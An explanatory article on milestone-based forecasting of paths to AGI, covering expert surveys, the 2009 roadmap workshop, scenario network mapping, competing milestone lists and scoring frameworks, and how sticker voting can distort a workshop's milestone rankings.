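# Milestone-based forecasting of paths to artificial general intelligence

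## Why forecasters began to map routes to AGI

Milestone-based forecasting estimates how, and roughly when, artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A milestone is a specified achievement short of AGI that people can recognise when it happens and that they think is relevant to the route there. Examples include a program that learns an unfamiliar video game from the screen alone and a robot that makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Forecasters who use this method list milestones, argue about which ones matter, and try to establish which depend on which. The more familiar kind of AI forecast is a timeline, which gives a date for AGI or a probability for each year.

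Forecasts vary with how the goal is defined. Many surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, although some studies define it less strictly. Since "every task" includes manual work, a person could predict a later date for HLMI than for AGI without contradiction. The forecasting researcher Ross Gruetzemacher, in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), nevertheless treats forecasts of HLMI, AGI and human-level AI as equivalent, and points out that no definitive test for human-level intelligence exists. Pooling the forecasts provides more data but averages answers to different questions.

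### What a survey of dates leaves out

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) traces expert polls on AI back to one that Donald Michie took in 1972, and reports a new poll taken at three AI conferences in 2018. Polls cost little to run, and anyone planning a budget or a law needs some idea of when AGI might arrive. The weakness of polling is easiest to see in a small survey from 2009.

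*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of people at AGI-09, the 2009 conference on AGI. According to AI Impacts' summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, 21 responded. Their median dates for AI passing the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be taken for a person, were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The survey also covered three other milestones: solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level. Respondents agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the others, but on almost nothing else about the order.

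Two people could both predict that a program would pass the Turing test in 2040, while one expected Nobel-quality science well before then and the other well after. If a program did Nobel-quality work in 2030 but still could not hold a conversation, only the second person would have to rethink their whole picture of AI progress, and nobody could have identified that person from the Turing test dates alone. Date predictions also reveal little about what people think is holding AI back. AI Impacts notes that predictions moved by only a few years when respondents imagined an extra $100 billion in funding (or $1 billion, because of a typing error in some questionnaires). Presumably most of them did not think money was the bottleneck, but their dates don't show what they thought it was.

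Gruetzemacher calls AI forecasts that consist only of dates "undesirable". Nobody knows whether human-level AI will come from a single algorithm or from many components that engineers join together, so a forecasting method has to cover several possible paths. He also says that even superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, do no better than a coin toss on events more than five years away. Superforecasting grew out of tournaments for the US intelligence services, and it is unclear how far the five-year limit applies to technology. If it does apply, forecasters have a reason to ask people about nearer events and draw conclusions about AGI from the answers.

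Writing a path down can also help forecasters find inconsistencies in their own thinking. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, a set of materials for one such exercise, gives the example of people who realise that two of their views seem incompatible. Policymakers have a more practical reason to map paths, which is to learn what to watch for. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described an expert discussion in which estimates of AGI timelines varied widely. Participants wanted to focus instead on particular capabilities, such as automating a substantial part of research and development or working autonomously over long periods. A government can watch for such capabilities without first settling on a year for AGI.

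### The 2009 roadmap workshop

In October 2009, AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organized a workshop at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw a roadmap to AGI. Thirteen experts attended, all of whom worked mainly on human-level AI (HLAI), according to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019). Goertzel hoped for a series of milestones "along an agreed upon path" from the AI of the day to AGI.

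Roadmaps are a common tool in technology management. The semiconductor industry has used them to align its plans, and they typically show one line of development from a known starting point to a desired result. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) explains that the workshop had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed result. The group therefore decided to map the landscape first and then place milestones in it, leaving researchers to choose among several routes.

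They took their destination from a 2005 proposal by Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. Choosing a starting point was harder because each school of AGI research begins from different assumptions. They settled on human development from birth to adulthood and used two theories of it as the axes of their map.

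One axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described stages of individual development: sensing and moving (birth to 2 years), forming mental images and language without yet coordinating them logically (2 to 6), basic logic and number (6 to adolescence), and reasoning about hypothetical cases (adolescence onward). The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the social side of development. It runs from internalisation, in which speech turns into silent thought, through the "zone of proximal development", where a child can manage a task only with help, to the use of cultural tools such as books and calculators. Psychologists often treat the two theories as rivals, but Adams and colleagues regard them as partial descriptions of one process. A machine with full human-level intelligence would sit at the far end of both axes.

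They put seven scenarios on this grid. They define a scenario as a set of tasks in a specified environment, together with assumptions about how the system interacts with it.

- General video-game learning: the system gets the picture, the sound and a controller, with no access to the game's code, and must learn to succeed at many games, including some its makers have never seen. The range starts with games simpler than Pong, and the scenario stretches across all levels of the map.
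- Preschool learning: a robot or a virtual character takes part in a nursery with blocks, balls and conversation, and faces variants of the tests that psychologists give to small children. It sits in the lower middle of the map.
- Story and scene comprehension: the system retells a story as a sequence of film, or watches a film and describes it in words. It runs from the lower middle to the high levels.
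- Reading comprehension: the system works through the grade-school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, and takes the tests that children take. Its place is from the middle to the high levels.
- School learning: the system joins a real high-school class as an avatar on a screen. It receives its surroundings in symbolic form, so that researchers can study learning and social behaviour before anyone has solved vision or speech. It stands about level with reading comprehension but makes more use of cultural tools.
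- The Wozniak test: a robot knocks at an unfamiliar house, explains itself, finds the kitchen and makes coffee to the householder's taste. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had doubted that any robot ever would. It is high on the map, though short of full human intelligence.
- Nilsson's employment test: one general-purpose system can learn to do any of the thousands of jobs that people do. It lies at the top.

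The group wanted scenarios that a narrow program could not get through by a trick. They borrowed a checklist from the cognitive scientists John Laird and Robert Wray, which has eight characteristics for environments, tasks and agents (for instance, other agents affect the outcome) and twelve requirements for the system (for instance, it takes on new tasks without reprogramming). In the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the participant who devised the coffee test defends it by arguing that a team bent on cheating would find it cheaper to build a coffee machine into the robot than to hand-code all the skills. General learning ability is the economical way to pass for a team that follows the rules.

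The workshop placed milestones on a map but did not chart a route between them, and only the rising demands of human development connect them. According to the Foresight Institute account, this was mainly because researchers did not know how intelligence works, which parts of it are essential, or whether it rests on a few powerful principles or only a jumble of techniques. Gruetzemacher and Paradice, drawing on Goertzel's later recollections, also attribute it to participants' tendency to argue for roadmaps that matched their own research.

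Adams and colleagues say they deliberately left the milestones unordered. Researchers in deep learning and developmental robotics often assumed that perception and movement should come before language and inference, while those who built on logic preferred to start with language and inference and add perception later. Any fixed sequence would have favoured one camp at a time when the field badly needed cooperation. That is a fair reason, but without an order or links between milestones, passing one tells an observer little about how much closer the next has come. The best the group could offer was a rough measure based on 14 areas of competence. A system that did well on tasks covering half of these areas, in several scenarios, could count as very substantial progress, and one that covered 90 percent could count as almost there.

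Afterwards, the organisers compared AGI to a mountain peak. Many paths might lead up, and it is difficult to tell from the bottom which is the easiest. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2014) later concluded that recognising AGI itself might be fairly straightforward, and that how to measure partial progress is more disputed. One possible test for AGI was whether a robot could graduate from university. Goertzel also wrote a roadmap with one co-author, so only two people had to agree on a route instead of 13. *From here to AGI* (Goertzel and Yu) starts from existing, half-built cognitive architectures and proposes that developers work on early applications in several areas at once.

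### From a roadmap to a network

In 2016, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published a roadmap that describes a complete training course for a machine. A scripted teacher sets tasks in a simulated "kindergarten", and the learner picks up language and skills from scratch. They had no concrete plan for the harder elements, such as long-term memory. In 2017, Brenden Lake and colleagues listed the ingredients they thought a machine needs to learn as people do, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, an understanding of causes, and the ability to build new concepts from old ones.

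Gruetzemacher and Paradice found both useful but noted that neither group had shown how the pieces affect one another. They thought nobody had ever made a true map of the subject, by which they meant a directed graph, a diagram of points joined by arrows. The points are milestones or technologies, and an arrow from one to another means that progress on the first helps, or is necessary for, the second. Such a graph can show many routes at once, including routes that share some points and then separate. A reader can compare what each route would require and see which points lie on nearly all of them.

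Forecasters found a method for mapping routes to AGI in scenario planning, the practice of preparing for several possible futures. Dennis List of the University of Adelaide had developed scenario network mapping (SNM) because he was dissatisfied with the usual way of planning. In *From scenario planning to scenario network mapping*, List (2007) writes that planners normally produce three or four scenarios, each five to ten pages long and each a self-contained world. He cites a 1997 study of the internet that crossed two questions (interactive or passive use, a mass or a minority audience) to get four alternative futures, all of which came true together. Planners still work this way. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* derives five core scenarios from the speed of AI progress and the concentration of its development. Some of these could also happen together if,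 say, AI automated research quickly in some fields and slowly in others.

SNM replaces the few long scenarios with many small, linked ones. The basic unit is the event tree, which List adapted from a planning tool of the German aid agency GTZ. An event forms the trunk, its causes are the roots on the left, and its outcomes are the branches on the right. This structure is based on the idea that nothing happens for a single reason and few events have a single result. An outcome in one tree can be a cause in another, and joining the trees at these points forms the network. About 20 people, from as many interested groups as possible, build it over four half-day workshops. They work forward from the present, then backward from a target date, and then fill in the period between. An exercise typically collects about 200 events, too many to take in, so the participants merge them into 40 or 50 larger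 ones. Finally, they ask who could make each link happen and why, which reveals the underlying motives and worldviews. When circumstances change, the group can replace one small piece without starting again, whereas a conventional set of scenarios can take a company like Shell more than a year to produce.

### The 2019 workshop proposal

In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice adapted this procedure in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* into a method called AGI-SNM. They used technologies as the points instead of List's events. They kept what List called the holonic principle, that every point is part of a larger system and also a system of smaller parts. A group that cannot say anything useful about a vague item can therefore break it down further. They replaced List's closing session on motives and worldviews with a session that adds milestones.

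| Session | Purpose | Approximate hours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying the present and future | Trace the technologies and recent milestones that led to today's AI | 3 | Linked event trees for the most important recent milestones |
| 2. Identifying paths to the future | Name the different visions of AGI; work forward from the present and backward from each vision | 5 | Event trees for the technologies on the way |
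| 3. Connecting the present and future | Join the trees, vote, cut the map down and find the gaps | 5 | A connected map, with new trees for the gaps |
| 4. Mapping the paths and milestones | Settle the final links and choose milestones for each technology area | 3 | The finished map with its milestone layer |

An organisation can hold the sessions over two long days or spread them over up to four weeks. The proposed group size is 15 to 20 experts. Fewer than 10 would give too narrow a range of views, and larger groups take longer and become chaotic.

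The finished map should have one layer of technologies that might go into AGI, linked by arrows, and another of milestones, each belonging to a path through the technologies. Earlier efforts had each produced only one of the two, milestones from the 2009 group and components from Lake and colleagues. The two-layer layout also eases the disagreement that made the roadmap fail, because advocates of rival designs can each have a path on the same map without agreeing on one route. Paths meet where they need the same technology. Gruetzemacher and Paradice illustrate the layout only with a generic diagram.

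The method has had few trials. The 2019 proposal reports one development workshop, with early-career AGI researchers, which helped to shape the procedure. A large majority of participants found it illuminating and very valuable, which is encouraging but isn't evidence that the map is accurate. The proposal recommends more development workshops and leaves a full manual to later research. Gruetzemacher's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), reports that he "developed and demonstrated" two new scenario-mapping methods, and its results include forecasts from two of the techniques he tried. No full AGI-SNM map by leading experts appears to have been published since. It is therefore still unclear whether senior researchers with rival designs would agree on the arrows more readily than the 2009 group agreed on a route.

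## Listing milestones for each research area

In the first session of an AGI-SNM workshop, the experts name the core technologies driving AI research and split into a group for each. Gruetzemacher and Paradice let the experts choose the technologies. Experts meeting today might pick large language model training, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward), memory, and robotics. Each group uses large sticky notes to list milestones its area has recently reached. After a vote, the experts build an event tree around each of the most important notes, and the facilitator joins the trees with ribbon.

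List's reason for starting in the recent past is that the present can itself be uncertain, as it is in AI. By 2019, some of the decade's most impressive advances had come in learning video games and in reading and grade-school tasks, areas that made up over half of the 2009 roadmap, yet Gruetzemacher and Paradice called the amount of true progress debatable. Experts who disagree about how far AI has come will probably disagree about the next step too, and the first session reveals this disagreement before anyone has drawn a path. Scenario planners also argue more generally for studying history. In *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) cite the speculative bubbles that have recurred since the Dutch tulip mania as a lesson that people keep failing to learn.

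Starting with groups formed around today's leading technologies leaves nobody assigned to the neglected ones, so a less fashionable approach may not enter the map until the second session, when participants work backward from their visions of AGI.

Participants list future milestones in the fourth session, after they have settled the links between technologies. They first name the core groups of future technologies, which may differ from the groups they began with, and split into subgroups again. Each subgroup proposes milestones for its own area and attaches them to the relevant paths, using notes of a different colour from the technologies. The participants then vote on which milestones are most relevant and plausible, and the facilitator helps them remove the rest. Gruetzemacher and Paradice encourage bold suggestions, since the vote will remove the poor ones. Groups short of ideas can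 borrow from the task lists in surveys of AI researchers or from expert interviews on the limits of deep learning. Because the technology map comes first, each milestone has to belong to something on it, which helps keep participants from listing impressive feats that no path requires.

### Techniques, capabilities and effects

The notes on the wall will describe different kinds of achievement. A group working on memory might propose a technique, such as a method that lets a model keep adjusting itself as it works; a capability, such as recalling why a client rejected a design three months ago; or an effect, such as firms handing a tenth of their client accounts to AI in a given year. Each kind is evidence of something different.

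A technique used as a milestone can give early warning, because researchers often publish a method before any product uses it. Techniques also fit naturally on a map of technologies. But a method that works in a small experiment may fail at scale, or a rival method may make it unnecessary. Someone who watches only for particular techniques could miss an AGI built another way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by specifying what a system should accomplish without prescribing how.

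Observers can test for a capability regardless of the method behind it, but a pass does not show whether the system has the general ability or a workaround. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls such workarounds "capability contortions". Its main example is a model that takes in a huge amount of text at once to make up for having no lasting memory. This is good enough for questions about one long document, but it breaks down on work that builds up over days or weeks.

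Effects are harder to fake because they show that people found a system worth using at its real price. But they also depend on laws, habits and costs, so they can lag well behind the capability. A large effect also doesn't have to come from a general system. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

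### What makes a milestone usable

Forecasters need to be able to tell whether a milestone has happened. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, shows how much this depends on the milestone's wording. In August, the post reviewed ten predictions from January about video games, event planning, video, game design and mathematics. Each area had an easier task, given about an 80% chance of success by the end of the year, and a harder one, given about a 20% chance.

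Some predictions had an observable threshold. One was that AI would solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July several systems got full marks. Another was that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science, which required both finding a result and writing it up. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several readers doubted that an agent could explain its results well enough to write the paper.

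A milestone's conditions matter as much as its threshold. The easier game prediction required AI to play Pokémon, or something equally difficult, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training and with only a generic scaffold (the software that connects a model to the game). Anthropic's Fable model then finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which counted as a pass. The harder prediction required AI to match a top player with 50 hours of practice at the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. Agents in one project won six of ten games at the base difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. They also used software tuned to that game, so even a much better record would not have met the milestone.

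A milestone should also state how much money and human help the AI can use. The post leaves open whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, because an agent might manage it only with more setup and expense than anyone would want for a party. Some developers sell games that they say were made almost entirely by AI, but the prediction allowed only a one-paragraph prompt, and the developers probably gave more guidance than that.

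Someone also has to judge whether a milestone has been met. One film prediction would count as met if the forecaster found the result hard to distinguish from a festival short, so other people would have to rely on the judgment of one self-described non-expert. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks who wrote a definition of AGI, who gains from a given verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. The same questions apply when an AI company sets its own milestone and then announces that it has passed.

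Finally, a milestone needs a stated reason for thinking it lies on a route to AGI. Otherwise the list will fill up with tasks that are easy to write down. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI, so this requirement conflicts with the demand for a clear threshold. In the August scoring, mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, while event planning was only about on track. A list of only exact tests would probably exaggerate progress, so some milestones that need human judgement are worth keeping.

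### Metaculus's two lists

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about when general AI will arrive, each with four conditions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the less demanding question. It requires a system to pass a fairly weak Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice.

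The stronger question, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces in part, asks for more:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask it.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on a large set of multiple-choice questions from many fields.
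- It gets 90% of the interview-level problems right in APPS, a set of programming exercises, according to the summary in *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*

These conditions set clear thresholds and name a judge, since Metaculus's administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed. They are less clear about reliability, because the system must pass the Turing test "reliably" yet a single demonstration is enough. The main reason to think the list tracks general intelligence is that one unified system has to do everything on it. Andy Matuschak explains in his notes that "unified" means integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on a question or describe its progress while assembling the model, so a developer could not simply bundle four specialised programs.

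People counting milestones can easily forget this requirement. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the academic Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weaker conditions as met in February 2026, leaving only the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT. A later model could probably do all three, but his tally combines the achievements of three systems.

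In late October 2025, Metaculus forecasters' estimates were October 2027 for the weaker list and June 2033 for the stronger one. Nothing about AI differed between the two forecasts, so the gap of more than five and a half years came entirely from the choice of conditions. Part of it must come from the tougher Turing test, but the model car is the only physical task on either list. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows that by early December 2026 the estimate for the stronger list had become earlier, at April 2030.

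### The scores in "A Definition of AGI"

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They divide that thinking into ten broad abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and an AI that scores 100 counts as AGI.

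| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
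| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability is divided into narrower ones. Of the ten points for memory storage, four are for linking unrelated things (such as a face and a name from yesterday), three are for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three are for recalling something exactly, such as a shopping list. GPT-5 scored zero on all three. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models, so the score of 57 describes AI as of 2025.

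*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean of the ten ability scores, so strength in one area makes up for a complete absence in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. Its speed earns it nine points, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information should count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this, saying that a system could score 90 overall and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total.

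The same results can look very different when combined in other ways. GPT-5 had full marks in only two of the ten abilities. Leaving out memory storage would raise its score from 57% to 63%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give it zero because one score is zero. No formula is obviously correct, since the choice depends on whether other abilities can substitute for memory in real work.

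The list of milestones by Hendrycks and colleagues has a clear rationale and wide coverage. They describe tasks instead of fixing a dataset, which makes it harder for a company to train for the test. They appointed no judge, so anyone can do the grading, and two graders may reach different totals.

### Google DeepMind's 2026 framework

Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026. They argue that earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues', do not cover all of human cognition or compare AI with people robustly enough. Their list has eight basic faculties, which are perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, awareness of one's own thinking, and the executive functions behind planning and self-control. It also has two faculties that combine these, problem solving and social cognition.

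Testers first give the AI a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties, using private questions that it cannot have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the AI outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile with no overall score. A system might fall below the median person on some faculties, beat the median on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Even in the last case, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

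So far this is a plan for measurement, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Good tests are scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking, so Google DeepMind launched a hackathon to build some, announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

The two frameworks differ most on tools. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, since that is what users get and developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues think that when a model looks facts up because it cannot recall them reliably, the lookup masks a weakness. A chatbot with a good search engine could therefore appear strong on memory under the first framework and weak under the second.

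### How the list decides what counts as nearly done

A system might think, see and speak as well as any expert but have no robot body and forget everything between sessions. It would meet three of Metaculus's four stronger conditions and score 90 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. On DeepMind's framework, it would probably fall below the median person in learning and memory, which would put it in the weakest of the three example profiles. If engineers connected it to a robot that could assemble the model car, it would meet all four Metaculus conditions, but its score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale would stay at 90 because that scale leaves out physical skills.

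Verdicts on current systems diverge in the same way. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, using several families of definition and evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions required evidence about jobs that was not available. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is best read as a worked example. Aguilera Briones argues that phrases such as "better than the average human" do not specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions, and that those choices largely determine the verdict.

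Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) declared that a model called Astra met the consultancy's own definition of AGI, and it calls such a model "competent AGI". But according to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, Google DeepMind's older scale places current AI at "emerging" AGI, short of "competent". Forrester also says that today's models do not adapt to a person's preferences over months, a weakness that its definition evidently allows.

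### Five milestones for a worked example

Suppose that a workshop has finished its technology map and its groups have proposed five future milestones.

| | Milestone | Research area | Why it may lie on a route to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A system keeps what it learns over months of work | Memory | People get better at most jobs through experience |
| B | A system finishes month-long projects unaided | Planning and agents | If a person has to keep correcting the work, the person is still doing the hard part |
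| C | A system learns an unfamiliar job from a few examples | Learning from little data | Developers cannot train a system for every job in advance |
| D | A robot works in unfamiliar homes | Robotics | Homes test perception and common sense in places that no engineer has prepared |
| E | A system runs a research programme unaided | Automated research | It might discover the missing techniques itself |

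All five are capabilities. The case for D is the most disputable because it depends on whether AGI has to do physical work. E might come before or after AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from an AI that can do all AI research alone.

As far as public evidence shows, none of the five had been reached by early December 2026. Forrester's remark about preferences counts against A. For B, *Hurtling through 2026* judged in August that AI was still clearly far from organising a 100-guest wedding by itself. The evidence on C is older. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models from the spring scored below 1% on unfamiliar interactive tasks. Newer models may do better, but learning a job is a much bigger task than any of those. D requires a robot that does general housework in one unfamiliar home after another without help, and nobody has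 publicly shown one. For E, a leading AI company would have to lose more by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing its whole technical staff, and *Hurtling through 2026* treats that point as still in the future.

B shows why the wording needs work. On a loose reading it has already happened, since some of the mathematical questions that AI agents settled in 2026 would surely have taken a person more than a month. Yet the phrase suggests something broader. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo proposes rating systems by how long a person would need for the same tasks, and his examples for one month include founding a startup, supervising a large project and writing a new operating system. A checkable version of B could read:

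> One AI system completes at least 16 of 20 projects that would each take an experienced professional about a month of full-time work. An independent evaluator draws the projects from at least five occupations and keeps them secret until the test. At most four have answers that a computer can check. The system gets the brief, files and accounts that a human contractor would get. It may ask the client questions, but nobody corrects its plan or restarts it. It costs no more than the contractor would. Clients who do not know who did the work decide whether to accept it, and the evaluator publishes the results.

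The figures are arbitrary, and another group might reasonably ask for 18 successes or allow twice the cost. The test would be expensive, so a system might be able to pass for some time before anyone checked. But two people who disagree about B could now agree on what result would settle their disagreement. The new wording also does not specify a method, so a system that took careful notes and reread them every morning could pass B without having reached A.

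## Ranking milestones by vote

Experts can easily propose more milestones than a map can hold, so participants in an AGI-SNM workshop shorten the list by voting with dot stickers in the first, third and fourth sessions. Under the rules Gruetzemacher and Paradice propose, each participant gets a fixed number of stickers to place on the notes, and may spread them over several notes or put several on one.

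This is cumulative voting. If v(i, j) is the number of stickers that participant i puts on item j, the item's score is the sum over all n participants:

S(j) = v(1, j) + v(2, j) + … + v(n, j)

Each participant's stickers can add up to no more than the fixed allowance. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Tools and Training* describes the same rule with points, where each team member distributes a fixed number, such as 100, among as many or as few options as they like.

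Cumulative voting lets people express how strongly they feel, but the score doesn't show how many people agree. Ten stickers could come from ten mild supporters or from two people who each placed five. *Co-designing maternal mental health interventions and implementation strategies under climate stress*, which reports a workshop where 16 people had 15 tokens each, warns that its scores are counts of tokens, not people. Some groups allow only one sticker per item, as in *Rapid research and implementation priority setting for wound care uncertainties*. The score then equals the number of supporters but doesn't measure how strongly they feel.

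In the third session, participants vote on whole event trees and on the individual causes and outcomes within them, using different coloured stickers for high and low priority. Gruetzemacher and Paradice do not say how much a low-priority sticker is worth. Adding the two colours together would give them equal weight, so it is safer to count them separately. The group then goes through the trees with the facilitator and decides what to combine and what to remove. In the fourth session, participants vote on the trees they have added since, then on the milestones.

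### Duplicate notes split the vote

Suppose ten people, each with five stickers, vote on the five milestones from the worked example. The memory group and the agents group both proposed milestone A, so it is on the wall twice in different words.

| Note | Stickers |
|---|---|
| B: finishes month-long projects unaided | 10 |
| C: learns an unfamiliar job from a few examples | 9 |
| E: runs a research programme unaided | 9 |
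| A: keeps what it learns over months of work | 8 |
| A again: still uses in June what a colleague taught it in January | 7 |
| D: a robot works in unfamiliar homes | 7 |

If the group keeps the three notes with the most stickers, it keeps B, C and E and removes both versions of A, even though the two versions together received 15 stickers and B received 10.

Adding the two totals after the vote only partly fixes the problem. Seven people might each have put a sticker on both versions. If there had been only one note, they might have given it one sticker and put the other on a different milestone, and A would have scored 8. Nobody can tell from the totals what they would have done, so the group has to merge duplicates before anyone votes.

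Gruetzemacher and Paradice have participants merge duplicate technologies in the second session, but they list no such step before the first session's vote or the vote on milestones. Other procedures include one. The ballot paper in HQIP's *Nominal Group Technique* (2026), a template from a British health-care quality organisation, has room only for unique ideas. Interoperable Europe's *Dotmocracy*, a guide to sticker voting, warns that a weaker option can win when several stronger but similar ones split the vote.

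Merging notes takes judgement, because notes that look alike may differ in a way that matters. For example, a system could remember every fact about a client without getting better at its job, so notes on these two abilities describe different milestones. The people who wrote the notes should agree to a merger. If they don't, the map can show the notes as parts of one larger item.

### Different questions behind the same sticker

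Participants vote for the "most important" milestones in the first session and the "most relevant and plausible" in the fourth. A sticker could mean that the participant thinks a milestone is important, likely, coming soon or necessary.

One participant might expect capable home robots within three years but think that AGI needs no body, and so consider D likely and soon but not necessary. Another might think AGI impossible without lasting memory and expect that to take 15 years, and so consider A necessary but not soon. A third might doubt that AI will run a research programme before AGI arrives, but think that everything else would follow quickly if it did, and so consider E important but neither likely nor necessary. If each participant puts two stickers on their milestone, all three milestones get the same score. Necessity also concerns how milestones depend on each other, which forecasters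 can examine from a milestone's position in the graph.

Researchers who set priorities in health have a method for separating such questions. *Ideometrics* (Rudan and Sheikh, 2025) describes how dozens of experts propose ideas, the organisers merge similar ones, and the experts then judge every idea against each criterion separately. They answer yes, no or an informed maybe, or leave a blank if they don't know enough. Each idea gets a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion.

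In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) similarly asked experts to rate research questions about AI forecasting from 1 to 5, once for importance and once for feasibility. The question of how to identify the most plausible paths to transformative AI averaged 4.20 for importance but only 2.83 for feasibility. The question of what to learn from existing long-range forecasting techniques averaged 3.71 for importance and 4.29 for feasibility. A single sticker vote could easily have ranked the two questions equally and hidden this difference.

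### How a vote can remove the right route

In the early 2000s, many AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks, which now underlie all the leading AI systems. A panel of typical experts from that time would probably have given neural networks few stickers, so the vote would have removed the route that later worked, even though it accurately recorded expert opinion.

Combining many opinions works best when people make different mistakes, which then partly cancel out. Experts who trained in the same few laboratories and read the same papers are likely to share some mistakes. Adding more of these experts to a vote makes the result look more reliable without making it much more accurate.

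Cumulative voting gives a minority some protection. In the example above, two people who believed in a neglected route could put all ten of their stickers on it and tie for first place. One person alone would have only five, and the note would be removed. The group also looks for gaps in the map after the third session's vote, so it may notice a missing component between two surviving trees, but the loss of a whole route may leave no gap.

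Wrongly deleting a milestone is also worse than keeping an unnecessary one, which makes the map a little more cluttered. If the group deletes a milestone on the route that turns out to be right, people who use the map may not notice progress toward it.

### When people can see each other's votes

Participants put their stickers directly on the notes, so later voters can see what others chose. Suppose the first two experts choose B. A third, whose own evidence slightly favours A, may reasonably decide that two opinions outweigh one and choose B too. The fourth now sees three votes for B, although the third added no independent information. *Keep Ballots Secret* (2012) discusses mathematical models of this herding, in which a group can settle on the wrong answer when there is a limit to how strong any one person's evidence can be.

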